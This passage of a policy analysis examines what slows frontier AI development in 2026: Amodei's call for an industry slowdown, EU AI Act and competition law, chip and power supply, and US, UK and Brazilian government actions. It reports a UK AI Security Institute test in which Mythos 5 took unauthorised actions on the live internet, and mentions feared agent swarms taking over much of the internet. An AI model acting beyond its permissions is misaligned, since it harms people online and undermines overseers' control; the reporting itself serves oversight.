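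### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but not to stop. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

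Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts with desks, company laptops and almost the same access as its own risk staff. He also asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development together.

Constantin remarks that much of this had been law in the EU since August 2025, and that Amodei's essay never mentions Europe. This is fair for testing and incident reporting. But Article 55, which contains the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, does not limit the pace of development, require evaluators based permanently inside the company, or provide for competitors to slow down together.

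His essay also suggests that the EU duties had not noticeably slowed frontier development. As the head of a leading developer, he thought progress was too fast more than a year after the duties began. If they had noticeably slowed Anthropic or its competitors, he would have had less reason to ask for a new mechanism. They could still have had a small effect, since he was arguing for a much larger one.

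European law could even make a coordinated slowdown harder. Huijts points out that an agreement between competitors on how fast to develop AI might breach the competition rules in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, especially if it restricted innovation or harmed new companies. He thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be allowed. An agreement to limit output or protect established developers would be much harder to defend.

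Later proposals concern how to set and measure the pace. In *AI #197*, thezvi writes that Amodei described five elements of future AI legislation in a second essay. OpenAI proposed tracking the perplexity of its pre-trained models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

### Chips, power and the US government

The supply of chips limits every frontier developer. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This slowdown began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent drop is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

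If quarterly additions grew twofold a year instead of 2.5-fold, they would reach the level otherwise expected after one year almost four months late. Frontier development might be delayed by less, because a frontier developer could still outbid other buyers for chips. But no competitor could avoid the shortage by staying out of a particular market, as it can avoid a European rule by staying out of Europe.

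Power limits where the next large run can take place. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) at a Stargate site. Axios doesn't give the type of chip. If each was equal to 2.5 H100s, like the chips in Munich, 100,000 would need about 200 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity. That would be a quarter of the IT power listed for Abilene, so a run on four times as many of these chips would fill the site. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a developer that wants a much larger site usually has to plan it about two years ahead.

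The US government can act on a developer more directly than the EU can, as it did with its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it did not cause every slowdown in the summer. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Virkkunen also said that several US states were investigating the incidents, so American authorities may yet add requirements that affect training.

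### Rules of other foreign governments

Brazil has also restricted what data an American developer could train on. In July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or be fined 50,000 reais a day. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to give users clearer information and an easier way to object. Meta released Llama 3.1 while the ban was in force. As with the limits on European posts, the ban had no known effect on Meta's training schedule.

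On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models for the British government, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic names this among the incidents behind its August security changes, which included a pause in external cyber evaluations. A British government test may therefore have contributed to an interruption at an American developer, although no British law required the pause.

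Chinese rules on public AI services have less effect on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China. An international agreement could affect all of them. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for one in November 2026, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and that Canada had proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. If the United States joined such an agreement, it could limit training by developers in Texas, and they could not avoid the limit by leaving the European market.
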